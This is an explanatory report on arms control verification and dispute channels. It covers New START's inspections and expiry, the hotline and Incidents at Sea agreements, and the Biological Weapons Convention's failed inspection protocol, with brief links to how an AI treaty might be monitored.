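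Much of the Commission's work was routine. For example, the treaty provided for each side to share telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight, from up to five launches a year, and the two sides had to agree on the number annually. The Commission's published decisions from 2012 to 2019 set it at one launch per side each year. The Commission also agreed on how each side would acquire equipment to play back the other's recordings.

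A harder problem was how to count launchers and bombers that the United States had converted so they could no longer deliver nuclear warheads. It had disabled 56 launch tubes on its Trident missile submarines, four on each of 14 boats, and converted 41 B-52H bombers to carry only conventional weapons. These 97 items no longer counted towards the limits. If they had, the American total in 2018 would have been 897 instead of 800.

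Russia complained that it could not confirm the conversions had worked. The treaty required conversions that the other side could confirm, but did not say they had to be irreversible. The U.S. State Department (2023) maintained that it had shown Russia the procedures and converted items, and that Russia was free to inspect them. After further talks, the two sides reached an understanding on extra voluntary measures for the submarine tubes.

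The managerial school expects states to handle an ambiguous rule this way, but the understanding did not end the dispute. Russia listed the conversions among its grievances in 2023, and it had reason to worry that the United States could reverse the conversions. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million for work on reopening the submarine tubes, to begin after the treaty expired.

Either side could also use the Commission to raise concerns about new kinds of long-range weapons. In 2019 General John Hyten, who then commanded American nuclear forces, wanted to bring Russia's new weapons under the treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019). The Commission could discuss this, but adding weapons the treaty did not already cover would have changed Russia's obligations and so required a new agreement.

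### How the inspections stopped

The two governments agreed to pause inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, but notifications continued. In June 2022 the United States decided not to renew the pause, and in August it announced an inspection. Russia responded by exempting all its sites from inspection. It argued that travel and visa restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States. American officials replied that the inspectors had visas and could take commercial flights.

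The Commission was due to discuss the problem in Egypt that November, at its first session in about a year. Russia called off the meeting four days before it was due to start. *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* (Bugos, 2023) reports that Russian officials said the order came from the highest "political level".

On 21 February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, although the treaty had no provision for suspension. Russia stopped sending data and most notifications but promised to respect the treaty's limits. It continued to announce missile launches, as a separate 1988 agreement required.

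The United States called Russia's suspension invalid and retaliated in steps, which the State Department lists in *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023). It withheld its own data in March, then stopped sending notifications and revoked Russian inspectors' visas in June. It offered to reverse these measures if Russia complied again, but Russia did not.

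Some of Russia's stated reasons concerned the treaty itself, including the conversions and the travel restrictions. But Russia had complained about the conversions since at least 2018 and still agreed to extend the treaty in 2021. The main change since then was the war. Putin's chief complaint was that the United States and NATO wanted to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia in Ukraine, and Moscow said it would return to the treaty only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine. Heather Williams, an American arms control expert whom Bugos quotes, thought Russia had probably tried to use the treaty as leverage.

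Russia also objected to letting Americans inspect bases that Ukraine had tried to strike with what Moscow believed was American intelligence. This fits Coe and Vaynman's argument that states refuse inspections that could help an enemy attack them. That argument cannot explain why Russia cancelled a meeting in Egypt, which would not have given Americans access to Russian bases.

The Commission could not resolve this, because Russia's main demand was outside the Commission's remit and Russia would not attend. American retaliation also failed, presumably because Russia cared more about Ukraine than about receiving American data. The treaty's procedures had depended on an understanding that the two countries would deal with nuclear weapons separately from their other disputes. Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, rejected that approach in 2023, complaining that it let the United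 States pick the topics it cared about and ignore Russia's.

The numerical limits lasted longer than the inspections. In its report on 2024, the State Department had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the limits, but thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. Russia had declared 1,549 warheads in September 2022, one below the limit, so returning a single missile to service could have put it over the limit.

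According to the Federation of American Scientists, American officials made this assessment using national technical means. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and German arms control experts, judged that satellites and similar tools could count missiles, launchers and bombers well, but that confidence in the warhead count would decline without inspections. The State Department accepted that even full inspections would have left some uncertainty.

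Inspections helped keep the numbers down, but so did other constraints. Both countries had planned to modernise their forces within the limits, and expanding quickly would have been costly. Without inspections, however, the United States could no longer confirm that Russia was observing the warhead limit.

### After the treaty expired

The treaty allowed one extension of up to five years. In late 2020 Donald Trump offered a shorter one if Russia accepted new verification measures and a freeze on warheads, but Russia refused. Joe Biden agreed to the full five years in early 2021. In September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries keep to the limits, without verification, for a year after the treaty expired. Trump first thought this sounded like a good idea, but by January 2026 his view was "if it expires, it expires", according to NTI's *The End of New START*. Washington never formally replied,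 according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026).

The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reported that Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, argued that an extension would not have served American interests even if it had been legally possible. He objected that the treaty left out China's buildup and Russia's shorter-range weapons. The US Defense Department estimates that China's stockpile has nearly tripled since 2020, to a little over 600 warheads, and will reach 1,000 by 2030. China has refused to join disarmament talks while its arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Russia wants a future agreement to take British and French weapons into account.

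China's growth had also weakened the case for the INF Treaty. Because of that growth, a New START limit that was fair to both the United States and Russia no longer gave the United States what it wanted, and no change to the inspections could have solved this problem.

Reports conflict on whether the United States and Russia have an informal arrangement to follow New START. The podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. But Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, was not aware of any "gentlemen's agreement" to keep the treaty's limits, according to the news report *State Department Official*. Russian foreign minister Sergei Lavrov said that Russia would observe the limits as long as the United States did.

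Either country could expand its deployed forces fairly quickly. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load hundreds of weapons onto its bombers within days or weeks, while adding 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines would take many months. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles. If both countries loaded as many weapons as they could, their deployed arsenals would nearly double, though the Federation thinks this is highly unlikely. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators of New START, warned Congress that Russia could pull ahead if the United States started a race to expand deployed forces.

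The United States and Russia have resumed contacts but not negotiations on limits. On the day the treaty expired, they agreed to restore a high-level military channel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). On 1 October Putin said that Russia was ready to return to talks. Later that month Ryabkov confirmed that there was still no bilateral dialogue, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026).

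On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that their statement contained no steps towards limits. That morning Trump had told Fox News that when he asked China to stop building warheads, it asked whether the United States would cut 2,000 of its own. Xi's published remarks left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. The next day, however, Ryabkov saw no grounds for early three-way disarmament talks, according to the Russian state broadcaster RT's *Рябков* (2026).

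### The wider record

Inspected agreements between rivals had become rare before New START expired. The Alva Myrdal Centre, which studies nuclear disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden, keeps a database of 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021. In April 2026 about 60 researchers and students spent two days analysing the Centre's data.

Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted the agreements into four levels of oversight in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*. At the highest level, an independent body has access and can confirm what states report. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody checks. At the third, they can only raise concerns with one another. Nearly 40% of the agreements are at the lowest level, which has no oversight. Governments concluded 17 agreements at the highest level in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s,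 one of which was New START.

The exact counts deserve some caution because the categories behind them are not fully reliable. Wan and colleagues list SALT among the agreements with independent inspection, although the parties relied on national technical means. The INF Treaty and START did have inspectors, but they worked for the two governments, not an independent body. A two-day project may well contain other errors of this kind.

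The drop in new inspected agreements after the 1990s is large enough that it would remain even if a few treaties were misclassified. Some older inspection systems still operate, however. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year, and the body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention has about 100 inspectors. Wan and colleagues attribute the earlier success to a period of trust and shared vulnerability that has since ended. New START does not fit this explanation well, since the United States and Russia negotiated it well after the 1990s.

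A second group, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, asked why states sign agreements and then fail to ratify them. *Signed but Not Sealed* found no statistically significant link between failure to ratify and the number of verification mechanisms, the presence of dispute procedures, or whether an agreement had two parties or many. If anything, agreements with more verification had slightly smaller gaps between signature and ratification. Drawing on earlier research and individual cases, the paper suggests that domestic politics matters more. The US Senate, for instance, rejected a ban on all nuclear tests in 1999.

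States may still be wary of inspections despite this result. The database contains only agreements that governments concluded, and Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts that fear of inspectors will stop many others before anyone signs. A count of mechanisms also measures intrusiveness poorly, because one visit to a missile base can reveal more than several exchanges of data.

The third analysis, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, compared inspectors with remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals that send data from a site. It examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. International inspectorates used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as the parties' own inspectors did. The researchers therefore conclude that an AI treaty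 with many members should monitor computing continuously and send inspectors when something looks wrong.

The comparison cannot show that remote monitoring works better, because international inspectorates often monitor different things, such as nuclear material at declared civilian plants. Cameras and seals need the host's continued consent, as New START's inspectors did, but satellites do not. The United States was still counting Russian launchers by satellite after the inspections and data exchanges had stopped. All ten clauses in the database that forbid interference with national monitoring of this kind come from bilateral treaties, so an agreement between only the United States and China would have more precedents for protecting each side's own surveillance than for creating a neutral inspectorate.

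## Hotlines and naval incident talks

Russia kept announcing its missile launches after it suspended New START. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Miscalculation* that elsewhere, too, modest bilateral agreements on announcing launches have lasted, while broad, intrusive systems often fail because the parties share too few security interests. Hotlines and talks about naval incidents are similarly modest. The parties promise to pass on information or behave safely, and neither gives up any weapons, so they have almost nothing to bargain over.

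### The 1963 hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a long message in which Nikita Khrushchev proposed a settlement. Two days later Khrushchev had his final letter read out on Radio Moscow to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line, which opened that August.

The hotline was a pair of teleprinter links, one by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki and the other by radio through Tangier. The leaders did not speak on it. Each side typed in its own language and the other translated, which gave both time to think.

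Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, first used the hotline in a crisis in June 1967, when Israel went to war with its Arab neighbours. They exchanged about 20 messages. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, Johnson told Kosygin that the American aircraft flying towards it were only going to investigate. Without this message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war.

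Leaders used the line again during the India–Pakistan war of 1971 and the Arab–Israeli war of 1973. In December 1979 Jimmy Carter used it to demand that the Soviet Union withdraw from Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the Soviet troops, which Carter publicly called untrue. The line worked, but the dispute was not a misunderstanding that better communication could clear up.

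### Collisions before 1972

In the 1950s American aircraft flew along, and sometimes across, Soviet borders to locate radars. McKinney (2019), in a review of David Winkler's book *Incidents at Sea*, writes that Soviet fighters attacked them and more than 100 airmen died. Satellites took over much of this work from about 1960. The Soviet Union then expanded its navy, and the confrontations moved to the sea.

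American and Soviet captains steered their ships at each other to see who would turn first, or deliberately bumped the other's ship. Crews aimed weapons at each other and shone searchlights at each other's bridges. Soviet ships also got in the way of American aircraft carriers, which have to hold a steady course while aircraft take off and land. In 1967 Soviet warships collided with the American destroyer *Walker* as it tried to keep them away from a carrier. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) recounts that in May 1968 a Soviet bomber made several close passes by another carrier, the *Essex*, then crashed into the sea, killing the bomber's crew.

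The United States had proposed talks that spring, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. McKinney writes that Moscow apparently feared its young and inexperienced naval officers might start a clash between the superpowers. According to Smith in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staffs negotiated a text in only two nine-day sessions. The two navies' leaders signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

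### Rules, signals and yearly reviews

The Soviet delegation had asked for a fixed minimum distance between the two sides' ships and aircraft. This would have limited how closely each navy could watch the other, and the Americans refused. It was the nearest the talks came to bargaining over relative position. The final text left distance to the captain's judgement and set these main rules for the high seas:

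- Ships must follow the international rules for preventing collisions and keep clear of the other side's formations.
- A ship watching another must stay far enough away not to endanger or embarrass it.
- Ships and aircraft may not simulate attacks on the other side. Ships may not launch objects towards passing ships or light up their bridges.
- Aircraft may not perform aerobatics over ships or drop dangerous objects near them.
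- Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft.

In the agreement's first year, the two navies also worked out signals so captains without a common language could make their intentions clear. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to civilian ships. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the protocol resulted from the first meeting of the agreement's consultative committee.

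If one navy thought the other had broken a rule, it documented the incident and complained through a naval attaché, an officer posted to the embassy. Delegations led by naval officers then discussed the year's incidents at an annual meeting, which alternated between the two capitals. The Americans stamped their papers for these reviews "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY", according to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional association. At one meeting in the 1980s, a Soviet admiral admitted that a pilot had violated the agreement and promised to punish him. Soviet delegates to the Standing Consultative Commission rarely made such admissions, which could have put a weapons programme at risk, whereas the admiral's admission caused his navy only some private embarrassment.

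### Whether the agreement reduced incidents

According to the most specific figures available, incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. Pedrozo takes these figures from an article by a retired American admiral, and it is unclear what counted as an incident. Bogart, in another review of Winkler's *Incidents at Sea*, mentions that the book lists some 250 hostile encounters. At 100 a year, the navies would have reached that total in two and a half years, so either the two counts use different thresholds or the list leaves out many encounters. That incidents declined is better established than by how much. John Lehman, the US secretary of the navy, said in 1985 that they were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s.

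The improvement came during détente, the period of better relations that also produced SALT I, but dangerous encounters mostly did not become common again after relations collapsed in 1979, even though a more assertive American naval strategy brought the fleets into closer contact. This suggests that better relations were not the only cause and that the agreement may have helped. *Cold War at sea*, Winkler's dissertation, finds that both forces' behaviour remained professional, with small exceptions, and that the navies' own channel changed behaviour more than ordinary diplomacy had.

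*We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) quotes examples that Lehman gave in 1983. When the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at a review, "those practices stopped". The Americans changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers after the Soviet side complained. Such direct responses to complaints are good evidence that the reviews mattered. But Lehman had overseen the American side, and McKinney points out that Winkler uses virtually no Russian sources. The agreement probably deserves much of the credit, though nobody can say how much.

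### Why it survived crises

During the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposing sides. Pedrozo reports no serious incidents between them.

The reviews faced a harder test in 1980. That April, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of violating the agreement eight times around an American landing ship, the *Harlan County*, which was observing a Soviet exercise. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow in May. A Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the Soviets might then call the agreement broken and demand to renegotiate it. He also argued that the review was the proper place to complain about violations. The Americans went but declined the more lavish entertainment, and their hosts kept telling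 them that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

That remark helps explain why the talks lasted. The naval officers who ran them commanded, or had commanded, the crews at risk. The Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) calls this one secret of the agreement's success. The meetings attracted little publicity, so neither government gained much by staging a walkout. Both navies had the same obligations, and both had complaints. The agreement limited neither fleet, so a shift in naval power gave neither side a reason to leave. It also brought the Soviet navy some prestige, since the Soviet army had no such relationship with its American counterpart.

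In 1985 the US defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, postponed the annual review of the Incidents at Sea (INCSEA) agreement for six months after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany. Otherwise the reviews went ahead each year through the tensest years of the 1980s, when they were the only direct contact between the two militaries. The agreement outlasted the Soviet Union. The American and Russian navies held a review in Moscow in May 2021, after missing 2020 because of the pandemic, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

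### The US–China talks

In January 1998 the American and Chinese defence ministers signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. The Americans kept the words "incidents at sea" out of its title because they did not want to treat China as a Cold War enemy. Like the 1972 agreement, it provided for confidential yearly meetings, which the two countries took turns hosting. But it was mainly an agreement to hold talks, with no signalling system and no procedure for the two militaries to communicate in a crisis.

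On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 70 miles off the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on Hainan, where China held its crew for 11 days. In the first hours the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, could not get the Chinese foreign ministry or military to answer his calls, although the two presidents had had a hotline since 1998. The two militaries did not discuss the collision under the 1998 agreement until September, at a special meeting in Guam. They discussed it again that December.

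By then each side knew the other's position on military activity in the exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from shore where a coastal state controls fishing and other resources. China maintains that it can also restrict foreign military activity there, while the United States maintains that any country may gather intelligence beyond the 12-mile territorial sea. Pedrozo, a retired navy lawyer who helped the Pentagon negotiate the 1998 agreement, argues that the US–Soviet talks worked because both countries wanted their navies to be free to sail anywhere. He also points out that much of the later harassment came from Chinese fishing boats and cargo ships, which a navy-to-navy agreement would not cover. In 2009 two cargo ships stopped in front of an American surveillance ship, the *Impeccable*, and forced it to make an emergency stop.

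Weak rules were probably not the main problem, because dangerous encounters continued after the rules were strengthened. In 2014 China's navy and 20 others in the Pacific endorsed a common set of signals. That November the American and Chinese defence ministers agreed on rules for encounters between ships, including a ban on simulated attacks, and rules for aircraft followed in 2015. In 2023 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who was about to take over American forces in the Pacific, said that Chinese crews had orders to be more aggressive so that American forces would leave. China regards the American patrols as the provocation. Better signals would not remove the cause on either account. China may even benefit from some uncertainty. Kurt Campbell, a former American diplomat responsible for East Asia, argued in 2014 that Beijing deters others partly by keeping them unsure of what its forces will do.

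China has also repeatedly broken off military talks to protest against American policy, usually on Taiwan. It suspended the maritime talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island. The two sides had last met for these talks in December 2021, according to VOV World's *US, China resume negotiations on operational safety*, and did not meet again until April 2024. The talks might have been most useful during those 28 months, because tension was high.

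The U.S. Naval Institute article suggests that the US–China agreement is easier to suspend because two defence ministries signed it, whereas the 1972 US–Soviet agreement was between governments. A presidential signature might help a little, but the Soviet leadership could also have kept its admirals at home and rarely had reason to. China has treated the talks as something the United States wants, so it can suspend them in protest.

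The Chinese and US militaries have met twice a year since 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. They last met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, while Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were meeting in Shenzhen. Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet, adds in *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) that a separate group on crisis communication had met in Washington earlier that month. The underlying dispute has not changed. After the previous maritime meeting, in May, the Chinese navy agreed that talking helps front-line crews avoid miscalculation, then condemned American reconnaissance near China, according to Global Times' *Chinese, US militaries hold candid, constructive exchanges on air and maritime safety* (2026).

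### Whether such channels lead to limits

Channels like these, including the US–China channel for AI incidents, can stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack if both sides answer and neither wants a clash. They don't make either side weaker. Lehman praised the naval reviews while trying to build a fleet of 600 ships. Since 1998, China's navy has grown into the world's largest by number of ships. The Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition* summarises a talk by the Chinese historian Yuan Zhang, who concluded that the 1972 agreement changed the form of the US–Soviet confrontation without easing the tension.

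Supporters of such channels can reply that the channels make limits easier to negotiate, because officials get to know each other and learn that the other side keeps small promises. They can point out that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests less than two months after the hotline agreement, and that SALT I came a day after the naval one. But test ban talks had begun in 1958 and SALT in 1969, each before negotiations on the corresponding channel. More likely, the same wish to avoid nuclear war led to both the channels and the limits. The 1972 naval agreement led most directly to more rules of conduct, such as a 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities, which the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities* (1990) reproduces.

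The supporters' best evidence comes from the Black Sea, where two Soviet warships rammed two American ones in February 1988. The American ships had entered Soviet territorial waters to assert a right of passage, and the 1972 rules covered only the high seas. At that summer's review, a Soviet admiral called such voyages needlessly provocative. His American counterpart, Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, agreed and recommended that the United States back off. In a joint statement in September 1989, the Soviet Union accepted that foreign warships could pass through territorial waters without permission. In McKinney's account, the United States then tacitly stopped sending ships there to assert that right. The review had helped the two sides reach a bargain, though it concerned where ships could sail, not how many each side could have.

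McKinney thinks a similar trade could work in the South China Sea. Pedrozo suggested in 2012 that China, like the Soviet Union before it, might come to accept the American view of the law once its navy sailed farther from home. Chinese ships have since gathered intelligence in the exclusive economic zones around Hawaii and Guam, but China still objects when American ships do the same off its coast.

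## The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but leaves the technology legal, because laboratories use the same germs and equipment to make vaccines and medicines. Its members have promised to consult one another about suspected breaches, but they have never created an inspectorate. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

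### Why the powers signed

In November 1969 Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. Trials at sea in the 1960s had suggested that sprayed germs could infect people over a very large area, but his advisers thought the weapons acted slowly and depended too much on the weather. The weapons also added little to a nuclear arsenal that could already deter an attack, and because they were cheap, poorer countries stood to gain more from them.

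In July 1969, Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union wanted to ban chemical weapons at the same time, but it dropped this condition in 1971. That left little to bargain over. Under a complete ban, the two sides did not have to agree on how many weapons each could keep, and the United States had already given up the programme it might have traded for concessions. It could accept a treaty without inspectors because it lost almost nothing by complying and expected that a country that cheated would gain little.

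The convention took effect in 1975. Members may not develop, produce or keep germs or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, so whether it is violating the convention often depends on what it intends.

Article V commits members to "consult one another and to cooperate in solving any problems" (reprinted by National Academies Press). *Treaties are like roses* (The Trench, 2022), by the disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders, describes the procedure they later agreed on. Any member can request a meeting open to all the others, which must begin within 60 days. Article VI lets a member that finds another in breach complain to the UN Security Council. All members must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts, but the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each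 veto an investigation.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union already had biological weapons when it signed the convention, and it expanded the programme afterwards. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian developer of vaccines and drugs. Biopreparat and the military laboratories together came to employ tens of thousands of people. At Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, Biopreparat built a plant next to a civilian factory, with ten 20,000-litre fermenters that could make anthrax in wartime. Satellites could photograph the buildings but not the inside of the fermenters. Some Soviet officials seem to have believed that the Americans were cheating too.

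In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The United States asked for an explanation the following year, citing Article V, and the Soviet government replied that the victims had eaten infected meat. The United States suspected a leak from a military laboratory but could not prove it without access to the city. In the 1990s a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

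Western governments learned how large the Soviet programme was only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Britain and the United States then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, partly to avoid weakening him. Their experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and saw equipment that made little sense for vaccine work, but their hosts insisted that the research was defensive.

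A Soviet team that included Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official, visited American sites that December. According to The Trench, the visit convinced him that the secret American programme he had been told about did not exist, and he defected in 1992. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the Soviet violation that year and ordered the work to stop.

In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to open their non-military biological sites to one another, subject to the protection of commercial secrets. Military sites were to follow once the three had agreed on rules for those visits. Western teams visited Russian sites in 1993 and early 1994, and Russian teams then visited sites in the United States and Britain, including some belonging to the drug company Pfizer. Russia insisted on reciprocity, as the Soviet Union had at the Utah missile plant under the INF Treaty,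 so it matched each Western request for access with one of its own. The three never agreed on rules for military sites. Russia kept its main military biological laboratories closed, and the visits ended in 1994.

The managerial school would struggle to explain this case. The Soviet breach was deliberate and hidden, and raising questions under Article V did not end it. But nobody had punished Moscow either. Private Western pressure gained access to some facilities, and Moscow admitted the breach only after the Soviet state had collapsed.

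### Two formal meetings

The Soviet programme never came before a formal meeting under Article V. Members have held only two such meetings, both about accusations against the United States.

Cuba requested the first consultation under Article V. In December 1996 it found that *Thrips palmi*, a crop-eating insect, was spreading through one of its provinces, and it blamed an American anti-drug aircraft that had crossed the island in October. The United States replied that the pilot had released only smoke, to show his position to a Cuban airliner flying below. Cuba was not satisfied and made its request at the end of June 1997, and the members met in Geneva that August.

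The states parties heard both sides on the first day. Cuba asked for an investigation, the United States objected, and the meeting took no action on the request. The United Nations' *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997) records that some members thought the meeting had not resolved every question, while others thought that holding it had fulfilled the duty to consult. In December the British chairman, Ian Soutar, reported that the technical complexity and the passage of time had made a definite conclusion impossible.

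The Trench argues that the process still worked to manage the conflict, since Cuba let the matter rest. But neither side tried hard to establish the facts. Cuba could have asked the UN secretary-general to investigate the alleged attack, and the United States could have proposed an independent genetic analysis of the insects.

Russia requested the second meeting in June 2022, four months after it invaded Ukraine. It accused the United States and Ukraine of doing illegal military research in Ukrainian laboratories. *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* (Zanders, 2023) traces the charge to a Russian disinformation campaign that had begun a decade earlier. Russia presented documents as secret evidence, but many had been public for years, some on the website of the American embassy in Kyiv.

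In September 2022, 89 members of the convention heard Russia, the United States and Ukraine in eight closed sessions on Russia's bioweapons charges (Quinn 2022, *U.S., Ukraine Refute Russian Bioweapons Charges*). They reached no consensus on the outcome. Eight states gave Russia limited support, while more than 40 backed the United States and Ukraine (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Russia's alleged bioweapons claims have few supporters*).

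Russia then made the first complaint under Article VI, asking the Security Council to set up a commission to report by 30 November, according to Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022). Only Russia and China voted for the proposal on 2 November. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. The three opponents could have vetoed the proposal even if it had won enough votes. A few days earlier, a UN official had told the Council that the UN had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate, according to Global Issues' *UN still sees no sign of biological weapons in Ukraine* (2022).

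The two articles therefore fail governments that suspect a violation as well as those that are falsely accused. Without a trusted body to examine the evidence, Cuba could not prove its charge, and Ukraine could not get an official finding that Russia's charge was false.

### The failed inspection protocol

Soutar had ended his 1997 report by urging members to finish a protocol, an additional treaty on compliance that they had been negotiating since 1995. In March 2001 the chairman of those talks, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, circulated a complete draft of about 200 pages. Each year, every member would declare its biodefence programmes, its highest-security laboratories, its vaccine plants and certain other sites. A new organisation would visit some of these sites at random to check the declarations. A member that suspected a violation could request a short-notice investigation, including at an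 undeclared site. Hosts could cover equipment and restrict access to protect their secrets.

The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It had three main objections:

- Visits could expose trade secrets. American drug and biotechnology companies had a great deal to lose, since a product's value may lie in a particular strain or the way a company grows it.
- Declarations and visits could reveal which germs the American military was preparing for, and where its defences were weak.
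- Inspectors would probably not catch a cheat, who could work in a small undeclared laboratory or clean the equipment before they arrived.

The third objection is compatible with the others, because in biology an inspection system can be too weak to find weapons and still expose secrets. A visit to a vaccine plant can reveal how the company makes its vaccine without showing whether someone is making weapons elsewhere. This is an especially bad form of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off.

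American officials had some evidence of how easily a germ plant could be hidden. Around 2000 a Pentagon agency built a small one in Nevada from ordinary commercial equipment, partly to see whether anyone would notice, and grew harmless bacteria in it. The press revealed the project in September 2001. The reports also helped explain why the United States did not want to declare all its biodefence work, since a similar plant in another country would have looked like a violation.

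Supporters of the protocol hoped that the whole system would make cheating harder and give members a way to follow up suspicions, though they did not expect random visits to uncover hidden weapons. Chemical Weapons Convention inspectors were already working in commercial plants under rules that protected trade secrets. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, reported that 35 countries had called Tóth's text a basis for finishing the talks quickly, and that even Iran was ready to discuss it.

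At a review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate. According to the Acronym Institute, the proposal came less than two hours before the conference was due to close, and the 91 members present adjourned for a year to avoid outright failure. American opposition was the immediate cause of the protocol's failure, but members had also been fighting over export controls for years.

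### The talks since 2022

Members returned to verification only in December 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group must report to the next review conference, in 2027. Nearly all delegations broadly support its draft report, but the group decides by consensus, and Iran and Russia have raised objections. In August 2026 the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

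By the end of the penultimate session, delegations had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). This figure overstates how close the talks are to success, because delegations can withdraw their agreement to any part if the whole fails. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) explains that one of the hardest disputes is over how far states may restrict exports of biological materials and equipment. The last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026.

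A full agreement would prepare for two new bodies, one to advise on science and one to promote cooperation, and set out what later talks on verification should cover, but it still would not bring in inspectors. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 review conference, warned that failure could return members to where they were in 2021.

CBW Events credits the convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many had feared. That may be right, since a general ban makes it harder for a government to admit to a biological weapons programme or recruit for it. But the weapons' limited military appeal probably matters too, and the record is not enough to separate the two causes.

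### When civilian and military uses look alike

*Dual Use Deception*, by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, argues that how hard a technology is to control depends on two factors. The first is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. This depends on its size and appearance, how differently the two versions are developed and deployed, and how fast a civilian product can become a weapon. The second is how widely armed forces and industry use the technology, because inspectors who look at something used everywhere will learn other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe apply both factors to 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time.

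| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of checks | Warships: agreements that states monitor from outside |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear fuel production: agreement with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons and recent drones: no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner a "dead zone" and place biology there from 1953, around the start of modern molecular biology. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement they find in that zone, and they think its lack of verification supports their theory.

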